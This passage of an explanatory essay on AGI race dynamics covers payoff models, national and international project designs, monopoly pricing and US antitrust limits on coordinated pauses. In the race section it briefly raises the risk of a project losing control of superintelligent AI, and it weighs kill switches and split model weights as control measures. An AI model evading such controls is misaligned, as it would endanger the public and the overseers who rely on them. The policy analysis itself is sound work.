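In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and they profit from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each can threaten to accelerate in every later round if the other accelerates. Suppose a round without AGI earns each country 5 if both are careful and 3 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 8. Even with an expected harm of only 10, the threat keeps both careful if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. The threat fails if the chance is 90%, because there is little future profit left to lose. An agreement might therefore be easier to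 keep now than when AGI is close. The threat works only if each country can tell whether the other is accelerating.

### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to. People who want the United States to race generally assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that other governments know this. If they're right, three dangers follow:

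- A rival would have good reason to attack the project before it finished. If its spies could steal the technology, it might not need to attack, but then the American lead would disappear.
- An AI that could defeat any army could also destroy the country that lost control of it. To gain such an advantage it would probably have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.
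- Even if the project kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country. A race fought to protect democracy could end it.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, like the second row of the RAND table, in which each country would hold back if it trusted the other to. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. (Their printed table gives 2 to a country that holds back alone and 0 to its racing rival, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. Their explanation makes sense only if these two numbers are swapped.)

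With the numbers swapped, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. This supports their claim that inspections needn't be perfect. But in the RAND example with an expected harm of 30, that chance must be more than 53%. Nobody can measure these payoffs well enough to know which threshold is closer to the truth.

Another of their examples shows how a lack of trust can lead a country to build superintelligence despite the risk. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders think a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, they will go ahead.

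Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic that an agreement could be verified, because the data centres needed for superintelligence would be hard to hide. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will probably eventually let developers build it on ordinary hardware. They are also less sure that a rival would attack, since both countries have nuclear weapons and governments might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they saw AI rapidly improving itself. They consider loss of control the worst danger and suggest that countries share their alignment research, since nobody benefits if a rival loses control of its AI.

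These are arguments against racing, and a merger needn't be part of a race. A country could merge its developers to slow them down, but other countries would need a way to check that this was the purpose.

### Who would control the project?

A national project would probably get its aims from the president and the managers the president appointed. Congress could cut its funding and courts could enforce legal limits, but both might be too slow. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised internal auditors, a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, and plans for responding to an attempted power grab by insiders. These measures would be useful, but the auditors would need protection from the people they were auditing.

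An international project could prevent one government from controlling everything. William MacAskill offers an unusually specific plan for one in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work.

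The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to deploy it, would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these, but it would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

To guard against an American takeover, half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The switches would help only if the American government couldn't disable the ones on its territory. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founding countries, so that two thirds of those countries would have to agree before anyone could use the weights.

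Countries outside the project would get cheap access to its AI and a share of the equity if they agreed not to train frontier models. In RAND's terms, this makes losing less bad. But MacAskill also wants training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than they would otherwise be, and accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He hopes a bigger lead would allow the project to stop when necessary, though that again depends on its leaders being willing to stop.

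MacAskill tentatively prefers this plan to an American project, regulated private companies or a project led by the United Nations. The main doubts about the plan concern bureaucracy and concentrated power, so the disagreement with Hadshar and Davidson is smaller than it looks. Hadshar and Davidson mostly compare one Western project with several, and an international project with real checks would avoid some of what they fear.

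*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making one consortium the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Other proposals are for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that its member countries fund and govern together. But CERN doesn't stop anyone else from studying particle physics, so a similar AI laboratory would end the race to develop advanced AI only if it came with a ban on outside development.

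A third option is to centralise only the most dangerous stage. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a project that could do only pretraining and safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. This would keep prices down and make it harder for the project to use its AI for political influence.

The difficulty is deciding which stage of development is dangerous. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on hard problems and learns from its successes, as the most important way to improve AI today. If private companies could do unlimited reinforcement learning on the shared model, they could race at that stage instead. To prevent this, the central project would have to do the reinforcement learning too, or a regulator would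 have to limit how much companies do.

| Design | Who sets its aims | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| National project | The president and appointed managers | The president, or Congress and the courts more slowly |
| MacAskill's international project | The founding countries, with an American veto | Founders with working kill switches |
| Project limited to the dangerous stage | The law for the project, and private companies for applications | A regulator, if the law gives it the power |

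### Prices, mistakes and management

Race models often leave out what customers pay. Using the buyers from Arrow's example, suppose a unit of AI costs $50 to supply. Competing companies would sell 50 units at that price, and buyers would value them at $1,250 more than they paid. An unregulated monopolist would sell 25 units at $75 and earn $625, while the buyers' gain would fall to about $310. The combined gain to buyers and the company would be a quarter smaller than under competition.

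Whether merging competing AI projects is worthwhile depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose AI is worth 100 to society under competition and 75 under a monopoly, and competition carries a 20% risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out these benefits. If the catastrophe would also do 1,000 in harm, the merger only has to reduce the risk to 18% to be worthwhile. If the additional harm is only 100, the merger has to reduce the risk to less than 9%.

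Some economists and lawyers expect AI to become a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could, even if governments don't consolidate it. Goldstein and Salib disagree. They argue that training the best model is very expensive but matching it six months later is cheap, so followers keep prices down. If this is right, a single project would lead to high prices mainly because governments had banned the followers. But followers also spread dangerous capabilities, so a government can't easily keep prices low without accepting some of the danger.

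A single project would also have no competitor to catch its mistakes. If its reviewers missed a dangerous flaw 20% of the time, and a competitor's reviewers independently missed it 50% of the time, both would miss it only 10% of the time. The project could hire outside assessors, but they would have no independently built frontier model to compare with the one they were testing.

Poor management would also do more damage in a single project. Two teams with the same chips can make very different progress, and when projects compete, the staff and customers of a badly run company can move to another. Nuclear fusion may be a precedent. Public funding concentrated for decades on tokamaks, one type of reactor, and critics think better designs lost out. The example is unclear because fusion may have been slow mainly for lack of suitable magnets and materials.

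### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law restricts American AI companies from merging or agreeing to slow down. The Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of the three leading developers would be an obvious target for enforcement. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade.

Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But when competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

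Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. A company's lawyers might still advise against the risk, since the company could have to pay three times the damages if it lost.

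The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. A company that pauses alone is fairly safe legally but achieves little. Companies could each sign a contract with the same auditor, whose tests would determine when they pause. This would be easier to defend than a direct agreement, but the commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause effective also help prove that an agreement exists.

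Antitrust law makes it easier for AI companies to do joint research than to agree on a pause. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to research joint ventures, and a venture that notifies the government in time is liable only for actual damages. AI companies could use this protection to run a joint safety laboratory. But it generally doesn't cover limits on what the members research separately, which a pause would require.

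Uncertainty about antitrust law may already be discouraging AI companies from cooperating on safety. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust concerns could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked the agencies for clear exemptions for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

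The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would go further by allowing companies to agree to delay or limit AI development to reduce certain security risks, including loss of human control and dangerous self-improvement. Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks introduced the bill in July. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department first and, if challenged, prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce those risks.

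The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall security risk. The bill counts some Chinese AI development as a security risk, so officials could argue that an American pause was dangerous because it would help China catch up.

### A common rule without a merger

The bill would permit a pause but not require one, so a reckless company could refuse to join. Felstead points out that a law requiring developers to stop at certain levels of capability would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. Such a law doesn't seem likely soon, but that isn't much of a reason to prefer a merger of the leading developers, which would probably need help from Congress too.

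Hadshar and Davidson suggest a version of the rule that would require developers to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. If it worked, companies would have less reason to rush, but they would still compete on price and look for faults in each other's models. The government could also require all of them to meet strict security standards. The rule wouldn't pool the companies' chips, so it wouldn't give the United States a longer lead. People who think a longer lead would only provoke China would see that as an advantage.

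A merger may be easier to enforce at first, because a single project has no domestic competitor to cheat against. With separate companies, inspectors would have to check each one for secret training runs. But they would also have to check a single project, because its leaders might have their own reasons to hurry, and those leaders would be better able to refuse inspection. An international agreement could cover either arrangement, since foreign inspectors can look for large data centres whether one organisation or several own them.
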